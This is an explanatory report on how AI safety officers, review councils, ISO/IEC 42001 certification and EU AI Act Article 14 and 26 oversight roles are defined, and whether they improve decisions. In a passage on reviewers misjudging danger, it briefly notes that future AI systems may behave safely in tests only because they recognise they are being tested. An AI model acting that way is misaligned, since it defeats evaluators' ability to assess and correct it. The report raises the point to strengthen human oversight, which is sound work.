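# AI safety officers and review councils: how the roles are defined and whether they improve decisions

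## Who oversees AI safety inside an organisation

AI safety officers and review councils are the people and groups an organisation makes responsible for the safety of the AI systems it builds or uses. Some examine a single model before its release, others monitor a company's whole approach to risk, and a few can stop a project. Their titles vary widely (Responsible Scaling Officer, Chief Responsible AI Officer, Safety Advisory Group, ethics board), and it is hard to tell from them what the holder is allowed to do. All of these roles are forms of human oversight, which means people's ability to watch, question, correct or stop an AI system, or an organisation's decisions about one.

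That definition covers two different jobs. An assigned overseer supervises one AI system while it is in use, such as a radiologist who checks a diagnostic program's readings and can reject them. A safety officer is a named person responsible for AI safety across an organisation, whatever their job title, and a review council is a group that examines AI projects or releases. Officers and councils deal with earlier and larger questions, such as whether the hospital should use the program at all and which tests it must pass first. A hospital can get these decisions wrong even if its radiologists are attentive.

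According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (can change what happens), epistemic access (know enough about the system and the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions (the will to do what the role requires). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends these conditions with guidance on designing the overseer's interface. An AI safety officer or review council needs the same things, but a better interface will rarely supply them. Officers and councils get their knowledge from colleagues' reports, and their power from a charter, a contract or the goodwill of a chief executive.

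### Four forms and their powers

Organisations mostly oversee safety across their AI systems through a safety officer, an internal review group, a board committee, an outside advisory council, or some combination of these.

A safety officer gives the organisation one person to hold to account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most developed example at an AI company, a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and deployment decisions and oversees the company's safety policy. Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its policy does not clearly define the officer's duties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes both roles and scores twelve AI developers against 65 criteria. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

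In an internal review group, several employees make the judgement together. At the Emirati technology company G42, the governance board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without it. Members of such groups know the systems and the people well, but they examine projects run by their colleagues and sometimes their superiors.

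A board committee is a group of company directors that the full board has given a defined task and powers. It ranks above management, and its objections carry more weight than an employee's because the full board can replace the chief executive. At OpenAI, such a committee can review safety decisions, and the board can reverse them.

An outside advisory council brings in people from universities, civil society or other professions, and management may reject their recommendations. Members influence the company mainly through their ability to criticise it publicly or resign. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that nine of eleven members resigned from the council at Axon, a police-equipment maker, in 2022.

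The powers of all four vary in strength. The weakest is a right to give advice, perhaps only when management asks for it. Stronger powers include the right to see documents, the right to demand more tests, and a rule that no release goes ahead without the reviewer's approval. The strongest is the power to halt, which is the authority to stop or delay training, internal use or release without management's consent. An officer who must sign off on a release appears to have that power, but has it only if the chief executive cannot sign instead or appoint a more agreeable officer.

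Few developers commit to much of this in writing. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies, and the median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%. Only G42 documents a formal management committee for AI risk, and nine companies score 10% or less on oversight by a board-level risk committee. The scores measure published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it publishes.

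### The three lines model

Finance, aviation and other industries often divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains and last updated in July 2026. The first line consists of the managers who own a risk because their work creates it. In an AI company, these are the research leads and product managers who build and release models. The second line consists of risk, legal and compliance specialists, who help the risk owners, monitor them and challenge their judgement. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent assessment of how well everyone else manages risk (IIA, *Statements of Position*). Internal auditors may advise but do not make management decisions, and they report to the board so that they can raise problems without undue influence (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of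 Position on the Three Lines Model*).

The division helps prevent a common failure, in which two teams each assume that the other is dealing with a risk. It also helps directors, many of whom work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, therefore describes internal audit as the independent ally they need inside the company. At the time of writing, he found no sign in public documents that the large technology companies or the AI research laboratories had adopted the model, although the large companies did have internal auditors. In a later study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve developers examined similarly scored zero on involving internal audit in AI risk.

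A safety officer would normally belong with the specialists who monitor risk, but an officer who also approves releases cannot independently check those decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's policy whether its officer makes decisions or challenges them. The same can be unclear for internal review groups. A board committee sits above all three lines. In Schuett's view, a sufficiently independent ethics board could do some of internal audit's work.

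The model is open to serious objections. The risk owners may earn more from launching a product than from making it safe. The specialists who should challenge them may lack independence or technical skill, or see only what the risk owners choose to show them. Several layers of control can also create a false sense of security, because each layer relies on the others, and they slow the organisation down. Schuett takes these objections seriously but does not think they defeat the model. He acknowledges that his case for it is theoretical, and it rests on how the lines would work if a company staffed them with able and willing people.

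### Designing a review council

Schuett and colleagues give the fullest guide to the options for councils. They define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which covers most review councils, and organise its design around five choices.

A council's responsibilities determine which decisions it sees. It might advise the directors on research priorities and partnerships, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points at which to intervene. They also warn that adding a reviewer may lead other teams to test less thoroughly because they expect the council to catch what they miss.

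The choice between an external and an internal council is a trade-off between independence and knowledge of the company. An external council is a separate legal entity or a group of people under contract. Its members do not depend on the company for their careers, and a contract can bind the company to their decisions. An internal council gets information more easily and understands how the company works, but senior management can disband it, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome.

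Membership covers appointment, removal, expertise, time and pay. If the company picks every new member, it can steer the council over the years, so Schuett and colleagues prefer that the council choose its own later members. They would also bar the company from removing members over the substance of a decision. Members also need enough time for the work. Axon's council had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. That is enough for general advice but hardly enough to examine a complex model before each release.

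Decision-making covers a council's voting rules and whether its decisions bind the company. A high quorum or a large required majority makes a council less likely to act, and a council that cannot call its own meetings cannot respond to an emergency. Even if the company ignores a binding decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram and has no authority over the release of AI models.

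Finally, a council's resources are money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays a council directly can use the payments as leverage. Meta reduces this problem by funding a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for a board with an annual budget of $20 million. Information is harder to secure. Management can withhold a document, delay it, or hide the important passage in a very long document, so a council does better with several sources, including trusted employees and internal audit.

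The paper lists options with reasons for and against each, but does not measure which designs work. It concludes that an ethics board mostly supports or duplicates what other parts of a company already do, and is worth having as an extra layer of defence where the stakes are high.

### Five conditions for preventing a bad decision

The form of oversight, the reporting lines and other design choices affect safety only by changing what happens when somebody proposes something dangerous. A review prevents a bad decision only if the proposal reaches the reviewer, the reviewer has the relevant information, recognises the danger and objects, and management complies.

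Failures to refer matters to the council are easy to overlook because they don't appear in its files. Haste makes this worse. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argued that competition shortens the time for review and reduces reviewers' authority while the formal structures stay in place. The study relies on public documents, so it makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it affected a particular decision.

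In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". An external assessor is an outside organisation with access to a developer's models, safeguards or claims. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of one safety research group complained that the assessors had very narrow access and could not read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The complaint is serious because outsiders often learn which questions to ask from employees' casual remarks.

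A well-informed reviewer can still misjudge a danger. Few people have the expertise to judge one, and Schuett and colleagues add that future systems may behave safely in tests only because they recognise that they are being tested.

Objecting can also put a reviewer's future work at risk. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies because they want to keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports the remark and a proposal from the governor's expert panel that state officials, rather than the companies, assign auditors to evaluations. The concern is independence, which means that the people whose decisions a reviewer examines do not control the reviewer's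 pay, reporting line or dismissal.

Even a board of directors cannot assume that its decisions will be followed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The reasons for the dismissal remain contested, so the episode is evidence about the strength of a board's formal powers, not about a safety review.

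In an invented example, each of the five conditions holds with probability 0.8, given that the ones before it hold. The review then prevents a bad decision with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. A binding veto, treated here as perfect, raises the last factor to 1.0.

| Invented case | Reaches reviewer | Informed | Recognises danger | Objects | Management obeys | Bad decision prevented |
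|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Binding veto | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 41% |
| Half as many matters referred | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 16% |
| Veto, with half as many referred | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 20% |

The veto helps only as much as perfect information or perfect courage would, since raising any one factor to 1.0 gives the same 41%. The factors may also affect each other, because managers who know that a council can block them have a reason to keep matters away from it. On these numbers, if a new veto cut the referral rate from 0.8 to below 0.64, the organisation would be worse protected than before.

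Stopping more projects doesn't necessarily mean making better decisions, because reviewers sometimes object to harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company proposes 100 releases, of which 10 are dangerous. The review as first described stops about 3.3 of the dangerous ones. If 80% of the 90 harmless releases reach the reviewer, who wrongly objects to a tenth of them, and management accepts 80% of those objections, the review also stops or delays about 5.8 harmless releases. With a binding veto, the totals rise to 4.1 dangerous releases and 7.2 harmless ones, an increase of roughly 0.8 and 1.4. The veto is well worth having if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if it is a minor embarrassment. The calculation also assumes that management overrules good and bad objections equally often. If managers can tell them apart, an advisory review compares better with a veto.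 Frequent false alarms may also do harm if they lead managers to stop listening.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Real values for these probabilities are not available, and there is little direct evidence of effectiveness even for the much older three lines model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said that their organisation followed the model, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerned only internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but this is a measure of perceived risk rather than actual harm.

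It is difficult to tell whether review councils improve decisions, partly because nobody can count the harms they prevent. If a council delays a release and no accident follows, the delay may have averted one or may have been a false alarm, and outsiders cannot tell which. Deliberations are also usually confidential. Researchers can read a charter or a safety framework, but seldom the minutes that would show whether an objection changed anything.

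Comparing organisations with and without an officer can overstate the officer's effect, because careful organisations may be more likely to appoint one and would have fewer accidents anyway. It can also understate the effect if companies appoint an officer after a scandal or because their products are unusually dangerous. A randomised trial would avoid these biases, but Schuett considers one infeasible for a change in how a company governs itself. Companies also implement the same governance model differently, so a researcher can't be sure exactly what is being compared.

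Some of the five conditions are easier to observe than the final outcome. A researcher with access could compare a company's list of releases with the council's list of reviews to estimate how many matters reach it. Contracts with external assessors set out what the assessors may see. A written objection followed by a launch is evidence that management did not obey. Official inquiries after accidents can uncover the most, because investigators can often compel testimony and documents, but they examine only decisions that ended badly.

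## ISO/IEC 42001: roles in a certified management system

A company can announce a safety officer or a review council without showing outsiders that either does any work. Certification lets customers and investors rely on an auditor's check. For AI, the auditor works from ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply it. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and Australia did the same in Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024).

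### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to a management system, the documented policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to pursue set objectives. It does not certify that any model is safe. An auditor checks, for instance, that a company has decided how to test a model, run the tests and kept the results, but the standard sets no pass mark, and the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company with modest plans can be fully effective by this definition.

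The company also chooses the scope of its management system, which may cover the whole business or only one part, and must document that scope. If the scope is one part, "top management" means the people who direct that part. A large company could certify only its customer-service software, treat the head of that division as top management, and have a safety officer who never reports to the chief executive. A frontier developer could certify a product it sells to businesses and leave out the training of its models and their use by its own staff. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore read the scope statement first.

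### Roles in the main clauses

Clauses 4 to 10 are mandatory for certification, according to *ISO 42001* (2026), a guide for applicants by the American certification firm Schellman. Most duties concerning roles fall on top management. Under clause 5.1, it must demonstrate leadership by ensuring that the organisation has an AI policy and objectives, providing resources, and building the requirements into ordinary business processes. It must also ensure that the management system achieves its intended results. An auditor can test some of this by reading budgets and minutes and interviewing the chief executive, but management's sincerity is harder to assess.

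Clause 5.3 comes closest to creating an AI officer. It requires top management to assign responsibility and authority for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting to top management on the system's performance. The clause does not specify whether one person does both, how senior that person is, or whether they may also build the company's AI products. It also does not expressly require a written assignment, although an auditor will expect to see one. Because the authority concerns conformity, its holder can insist that a team complete a missing risk assessment or carry out an agreed safeguard, but the clause gives them no right to overrule a manager who has properly accepted a risk.

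Once the organisation has assessed its risks and chosen safeguards, clause 6.1.3 requires "designated management" to approve the plan and accept the residual risks, meaning those that remain with the safeguards in place. This is useful because a manager has to take responsibility for going ahead. But that manager can be the one who proposed the product and whose bonus depends on its launch.

Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence. This addresses a real weakness, because an officer or council member who cannot follow a test report is of little use. But the organisation decides how much expertise is enough, so a certificate from a short course may satisfy its criteria without equipping anyone to recognise a new kind of danger.

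Clauses 9.2 and 9.3 require checks on the system once it is running. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to find out whether the system meets both the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether people have put it into practice. The organisation must choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, and may hire an outside firm. The results go to "relevant managers". This is a weaker arrangement than one in which internal audit serves as the third line and reports to the board. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the system at planned intervals, using audit results, monitoring results and the status of earlier corrective actions, and to record what it decides.

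The text of ISO/IEC 42001 published by the Bureau of Indian Standards defines a "governing body", which can be a board of directors or one of its committees, but clauses 4 to 10 give that body no duties. A company can therefore meet all of these clauses even if its directors learn about AI risk only from the chief executive.

### Controls and exclusions

Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls in nine areas. A control is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk, though the definition notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. Two of the controls concern internal organisation. One of these, A.3.2, requires the organisation to define and allocate AI roles and responsibilities "according to the needs of the organization". The guidance in Annex B lists twelve areas that might need somebody in charge, including safety, risk management, security and human oversight, and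 a company could give them all to one person or divide them among several.

Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. Its guidance is more demanding than anything in the standard on safety officers. It recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with powers to investigate and resolve concerns, protection from reprisals, and replies within a suitable time. Contractors should be able to use the process as well as employees. Concerns are escalated to management, but the guidance does not provide for a report to the board when the concern is about management itself.

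A company may leave out an Annex A control if it can justify doing so. It assesses its risks, chooses how to treat them, works out which controls the treatment needs, and checks that list against Annex A for omissions. It records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, along with its reasons for including or excluding each control. One acceptable reason for exclusion is that the risk assessment found the control unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. For example, a company that buys finished AI systems might exclude A.6.2.3, on documenting design and development, because it does not design any systems itself.

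A company could use the same procedure to exclude A.3.3, the control on reporting concerns. A small company might argue that staff can talk to the chief executive and that a formal process would add nothing. An auditor could find this unpersuasive and challenge the risk assessment behind it, but the standard does allow the control to be excluded. Excluding A.3.2 would change less, because clause 5.3 would still require top management to assign responsibilities. The guidance in Annex B is less strict than the controls, since a company must consider it when implementing them but need not explain any departure from it.

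Published guides disagree about what the controls are, which matters to anyone checking whether the standard requires human oversight. Schellman calls A.8.4 the human oversight control and describes it as perhaps the most operationally visible one. In the standard, A.8.4 is "Communication of incidents", a plan for telling users when something goes wrong. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares the standard with a Singaporean testing framework, gives the correct title. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* contains other errors.

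| Number | Title in the standard | Title or subject in a guide |
|---|---|---|
| A.2.3 | Alignment with other organizational policies | AI roles and responsibilities (Open Security Architecture) |
| A.2.4 | Review of the AI policy | Monitoring, measurement, and review of AI systems (Open Security Architecture) |
| A.6 | AI system life cycle | Data governance (Schellman) |
| A.8.4 | Communication of incidents | Human oversight (Schellman) |
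| A.9 | Use of AI systems | Third-party relationships (Schellman) |

Schellman correctly gives the total as 38 controls, but its counts for the nine areas add up to only 27. None of the 38 controls mentions human oversight by name. The Annex B guidance covers it, most fully under B.9.3, which suggests that organisations might assign people to review an AI system's outputs, with authority to override its decisions. It may be sensible for an auditor to ask for override records, but not having them does not in itself breach A.8.4.

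### No required officer, council or power to halt

No clause or control requires a named safety officer. Top management may give the tasks in clause 5.3 to a quality manager with no safety background, or split them between several people. The standard does not require a review council either. In the management review under clause 9.3, the executives who run the organisation meet to examine how the management system is working, but they need not discuss any particular release.

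The standard also gives nobody the power to halt a project without management's consent. Its guidance does say that organisations should consider which approvals and sign-offs they need at each stage of development, and should set requirements to meet before release, which can include management approvals. They should also document a plan for failures, such as returning to an earlier version or turning off features. But if a system cannot meet its evaluation criteria, the guidance is to "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which allows a company to release the system with a warning or to change the criteria. When part of the management system does not meet requirements, clause 10.2 requires the organisation to control and correct the fault and deal with the consequences. The organisation could do this by stopping the AI system, but management decides whether to.

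These omissions are partly deliberate. The standard has to suit a bank, a hospital and a firm of five people, and according to its introduction it avoids specific guidance on management processes. A compulsory council would make no sense for the five-person firm. Because of this flexibility, a customer can learn very little from a certificate about how much authority the safety staff have.

### An audit of a 200-person company

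A hypothetical company of 200 people sells a program that ranks patients who phone a clinic by how urgently a nurse should call them back. Its chief executive puts the whole business in scope and assigns the roles as follows.

| Requirement | The company's arrangement | The auditor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership (5.1) | The chief executive signs the AI policy and sets a budget | Interview the chief executive and compare the budget with the policy |
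| Conformity and reporting (5.3) | The head of quality does both and reports every quarter | Read the assignment and the last four reports |
| Accepting remaining risks (6.1.3) | The product director signs for each release | Trace a sample of releases from assessment to signature |
| Competence (7.2) | A doctor leads the clinical risk assessments | Check qualifications and training records |
| Internal audit (9.2) | The head of quality audits the system once a year | Check whether the auditor is judging their own work |
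| Management review (9.3) | The chief executive and directors meet twice a year | Read the minutes and follow up two decisions |
| Reporting concerns (A.3.3) | The personnel department runs a confidential line | Ask staff whether they know of it and read the log |

The auditor finds that the internal audit is clearly not impartial, because the head of quality conducts it and is also responsible for the system's conformity. The auditor also learns that two engineers have never heard of the confidential line. The company hires an outsider for the internal audit, looks for other places where people check their own work, and briefs its staff. It then receives its certificate. The company might not have made these improvements without the audit.

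A few months later the company prepares a new version of the program. The company's own limit allows the program to rank no more than 1 in 1,000 urgent callers as routine. In a test on 4,000 recorded urgent calls, the program gets 3 wrong, a rate of 0.075%, which is within the limit. The doctor notices that 2 of the 3 errors occurred among the 100 callers who spoke through an interpreter, an error rate of 2%, or twenty times the limit. The sample is small and the true rate could be much lower or higher, so she asks for a month's delay to run more tests. The product director records the problem in the risk assessment, accepts the remaining risk and releases the new version on time. If the clinics receive 1,000 urgent calls a year through interpreters and the rate holds, the program will rank about 20 of these callers as routine.

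At the next visit the auditor finds a complete file. A competent person assessed the risk and objected, and the designated manager considered the objection and signed. A demanding auditor might ask why the limit applies only to callers as a whole, since control A.5.4 requires the company to assess effects on groups of individuals. But the company did assess the effect on this group, and the standard lets management decide whether to accept it. The reviewer had the information and recognised the danger, but the review failed because management did not act on the objection, and the standard did not require it to.

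The audit could also miss other problems. The auditor examines only a sample of releases, so a hurried one may not be checked. A sales engineer might connect the program to a children's hospital without telling the people who assess risks, even though nobody had tested it for that use. The standard requires a new risk assessment when somebody proposes a significant change, but this helps only if the sales engineer recognises the change as significant and reports it.

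The company could have protected itself better by writing a stronger rule into its management system, such as requiring the doctor's approval for every version released. Internal audits under clause 9.2 have to cover the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's, so a release over the doctor's objection would be a nonconformity. The company would then have to correct it and look for the cause. Certification can therefore give some force to a power that a company has granted voluntarily. The protection is limited because the chief executive can later withdraw the rule, and clause 6.3 requires only that the organisation carry out changes to the system in a planned manner.

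### Related standards and the European adoption

Guidance for boards is in a separate document, ISO/IEC 38507, which covers the governance implications of using AI, including AI policies and how much risk an organisation is willing to take. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it only in notes and guidance, so an auditor cannot refuse a certificate merely because the directors have ignored it.

Another companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers how to assess an AI system's impact on people and society. *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, a comparison by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists sections of the draft on allocating responsibilities and on an approval process. Those sections relate more directly to decisions about a single system than clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO/IEC 42006 covers the certifying bodies.

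The standards organisation CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without modification, so the European edition adds no officer, council or power to halt. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to publish or endorse the identical text and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This requirement does not oblige companies to seek certification. Certification also does not fulfil a company's duties under the EU AI Act, which has its own rules on the people who oversee high-risk systems.

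### The case for certification and the charge of paperwork

Certifiers are the most energetic advocates of certification. *Establishing Clear AI Governance and Accountability*, a brochure from the British standards and certification company BSI, argues that AI oversight often falls between departments, with nobody in overall charge. Certification makes a company assign responsibilities and document its decisions, and it gives customers independently verified evidence. BSI expects buyers to increasingly demand such evidence, as they already do for information security. This is plausible, because a clinic that wants to buy the invented company's program cannot inspect the company itself, and one audit is cheaper than a separate inspection by every customer.

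Some of the brochure's other claims go further than the standard. BSI promises "board-level visibility" of AI risks, but the clauses require reports to top management. It also promises defined points for human judgement in critical AI decisions, which the standard covers only in guidance. It says that organisations with established AI governance move faster, but gives no supporting data. BSI has a financial interest in these claims because it sells the training courses, preliminary assessments and audits. It does acknowledge that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

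Critics say certification rewards paperwork, and advice from the certifier Schellman supports this. Schellman describes the documentation as intensive and lists more than a dozen kinds of record, from the AI policy to the minutes of management reviews. It calls the statement of applicability the auditor's primary starting point. A company with good writers and a mediocre safety team may find the process easier than one with a good safety team and mediocre writers. The paperwork also takes time from people who could be testing the product.

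Schellman says a written policy is not sufficient. Its auditors want logs, records of problems that staff escalated, and evidence that staff have trained to review and override the AI's decisions. Such records are harder to invent than a policy and can show that a reviewer was active, but not that the reviewer intervened in the right cases. A log with forty overrides might reflect careful supervision, a poor AI system or a nervous reviewer, and an auditor who visits for a few days will struggle to tell which.

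The auditor's incentives are a further difficulty, because a company that wants a certificate pays the certifier and can switch to another. As a check, national accreditation bodies examine whether certifiers are fit to certify. BSI reports accreditation from British, Dutch and American bodies. Accreditation should help keep out incompetent certifiers, but the companies being audited still choose and pay their certifier.

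Neither BSI nor Schellman gives figures on whether certified organisations have fewer AI accidents or reject more dangerous releases. Comparing certified companies with the rest could mislead in the same way as comparing companies with and without a safety officer. A better study would follow similar companies before and after some of them were certified. This is easier for workplace health and safety standards, such as ISO 45001 and its predecessor OHSAS 18001, because employers count injuries. Good results there would be encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001 but could not be applied to it directly. An employer usually knows when a worker is injured, but a patient whom the invented program ranks too low may never learn why the nurse called late, and the company may never hear of the case.

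Until such evidence exists, a customer can learn more than the certificate shows by asking, for example, who accepts the remaining risks, whether that person has ever refused a release, and which controls the company has excluded. The standard requires companies to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a certified company may decline to answer.

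## The EU AI Act: people assigned to oversee high-risk systems

ISO/IEC 42001 covers human oversight only in its guidance, which certified companies may depart from. The EU AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk systems, for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

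The Act requires the supermarket chain to assign someone to oversee the ranking program, but it does not require a safety officer or a review council. Companies that train general-purpose models have separate duties and a separate code of practice.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Organisations must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. Since no regulator has yet enforced the oversight duties, evidence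 on whether they will work has to come from experiments and from older roles in EU law.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists five abilities that overseers must have. The table applies these abilities to the supermarket's program and matches them with the conditions for effective oversight from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

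| Article 14(4) | Ability | Invented example | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the program has seen few foreign school certificates, and notice if it ranks their holders low | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Remember to read some of the applications at the bottom of the list | Self-control |
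| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 means better than 70% of applicants or a 70% chance of doing well | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview an applicant whom the program ranked last | Causal power |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely | Halt the ranking partway through without losing applications | Causal power |

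None of the five abilities in the list corresponds to the remaining condition, fitting intentions. For example, a recruiter who understands the program perfectly and may override it at any time has all five abilities, even if their main aim is to fill the vacancies by Friday.

A provider can meet Article 14 by building safeguards into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers need the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue that a simple program needs little explanation or that an elaborate stop mechanism would be excessive.

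The stop button in point (e) is weaker than a power to halt. It lets an overseer interrupt a running system, but it gives them no say in whether their employer buys the system, and nothing in Article 14 prevents a manager from restarting it.

### Confirmation by two people

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as their faces, as when station cameras compare passengers with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

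A second person helps more when the two judge more independently. Suppose that one officer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If a second officer is equally accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But two officers who look at the same blurred photograph, next to the same high similarity score, will tend to make the same mistakes, so the share they both confirm will be between 4% and 20%. Separate verification should stop the second officer from copying the first, but the score can still influence both of them.

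The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because police forces and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems.

The police do face another check when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. Article 26(10) requires them to obtain authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They do not need authorisation when they are first trying to work out who a suspect might be, provided that they rely on objective facts that can be checked and that relate directly to the crime. Where authorisation is required, someone outside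 the police can stop the use of a system against the wishes of those who run it, which an assigned overseer cannot do.

### What the deployer must supply

Providers can build a stop button into a system, but they don't control who will use it. Article 26(2) therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. At the supermarket chain, authority might mean letting the recruiter interview a low-ranked applicant without asking the manager who bought the program, and support might mean giving her time to read the applications.

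Article 26 of the Act sets no minimum number of training hours, required qualification or maximum caseload. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The supermarket could give the task to a full-time specialist or to a store manager with many other duties. An inspector could object that the store manager lacks the necessary support, but would have to work out what "necessary" means for this program and this number of applicants.

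*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes teams that assume an organisational chart satisfies Article 26(2). A chart can show that an overseer exists and who they report to, but it is poor evidence that they understand the system.

The deploying organisation's duty goes further than the overseer's powers. If the organisation has reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The overseer will often be the first to notice such a risk, but the Article does not specify how her concern should reach whoever decides whether to suspend use. For the duty to work in practice, a company needs an internal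 procedure for reporting these concerns, and probably a named person to receive them.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. If the logs record both the system's recommendation and the final decision, an inspector can count how often the overseer disagreed. As with the override logs that certifiers request, the inspector cannot tell from the count alone whether the overseer disagreed in the right cases.

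### Responsibility at the provider

The European Commission's *Article 17* comes closer to the work of a safety officer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to maintain a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions. Point (m) requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every other part of the quality management system. These parts include design control, testing before and after development, data management, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents.

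Article 17, like clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, does not require a named safety officer or give anyone the power to halt a release. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, would add that the provider's compliance strategy should assign responsibility to top management and define roles throughout the organisation, according to VDE, a German electrotechnical association.

Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to be proportionate to its size, and since the 2026 amendment it has specifically mentioned small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups and small mid-cap companies. These firms must still reach the level of protection that the Act requires. A five-person provider can reasonably give several responsibilities to one engineer. Banks and other financial institutions can satisfy most of Article 17, including the accountability framework, by following the governance rules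 in EU financial law, but they still need the Act's own arrangements for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

### Data protection officers, who have more independence

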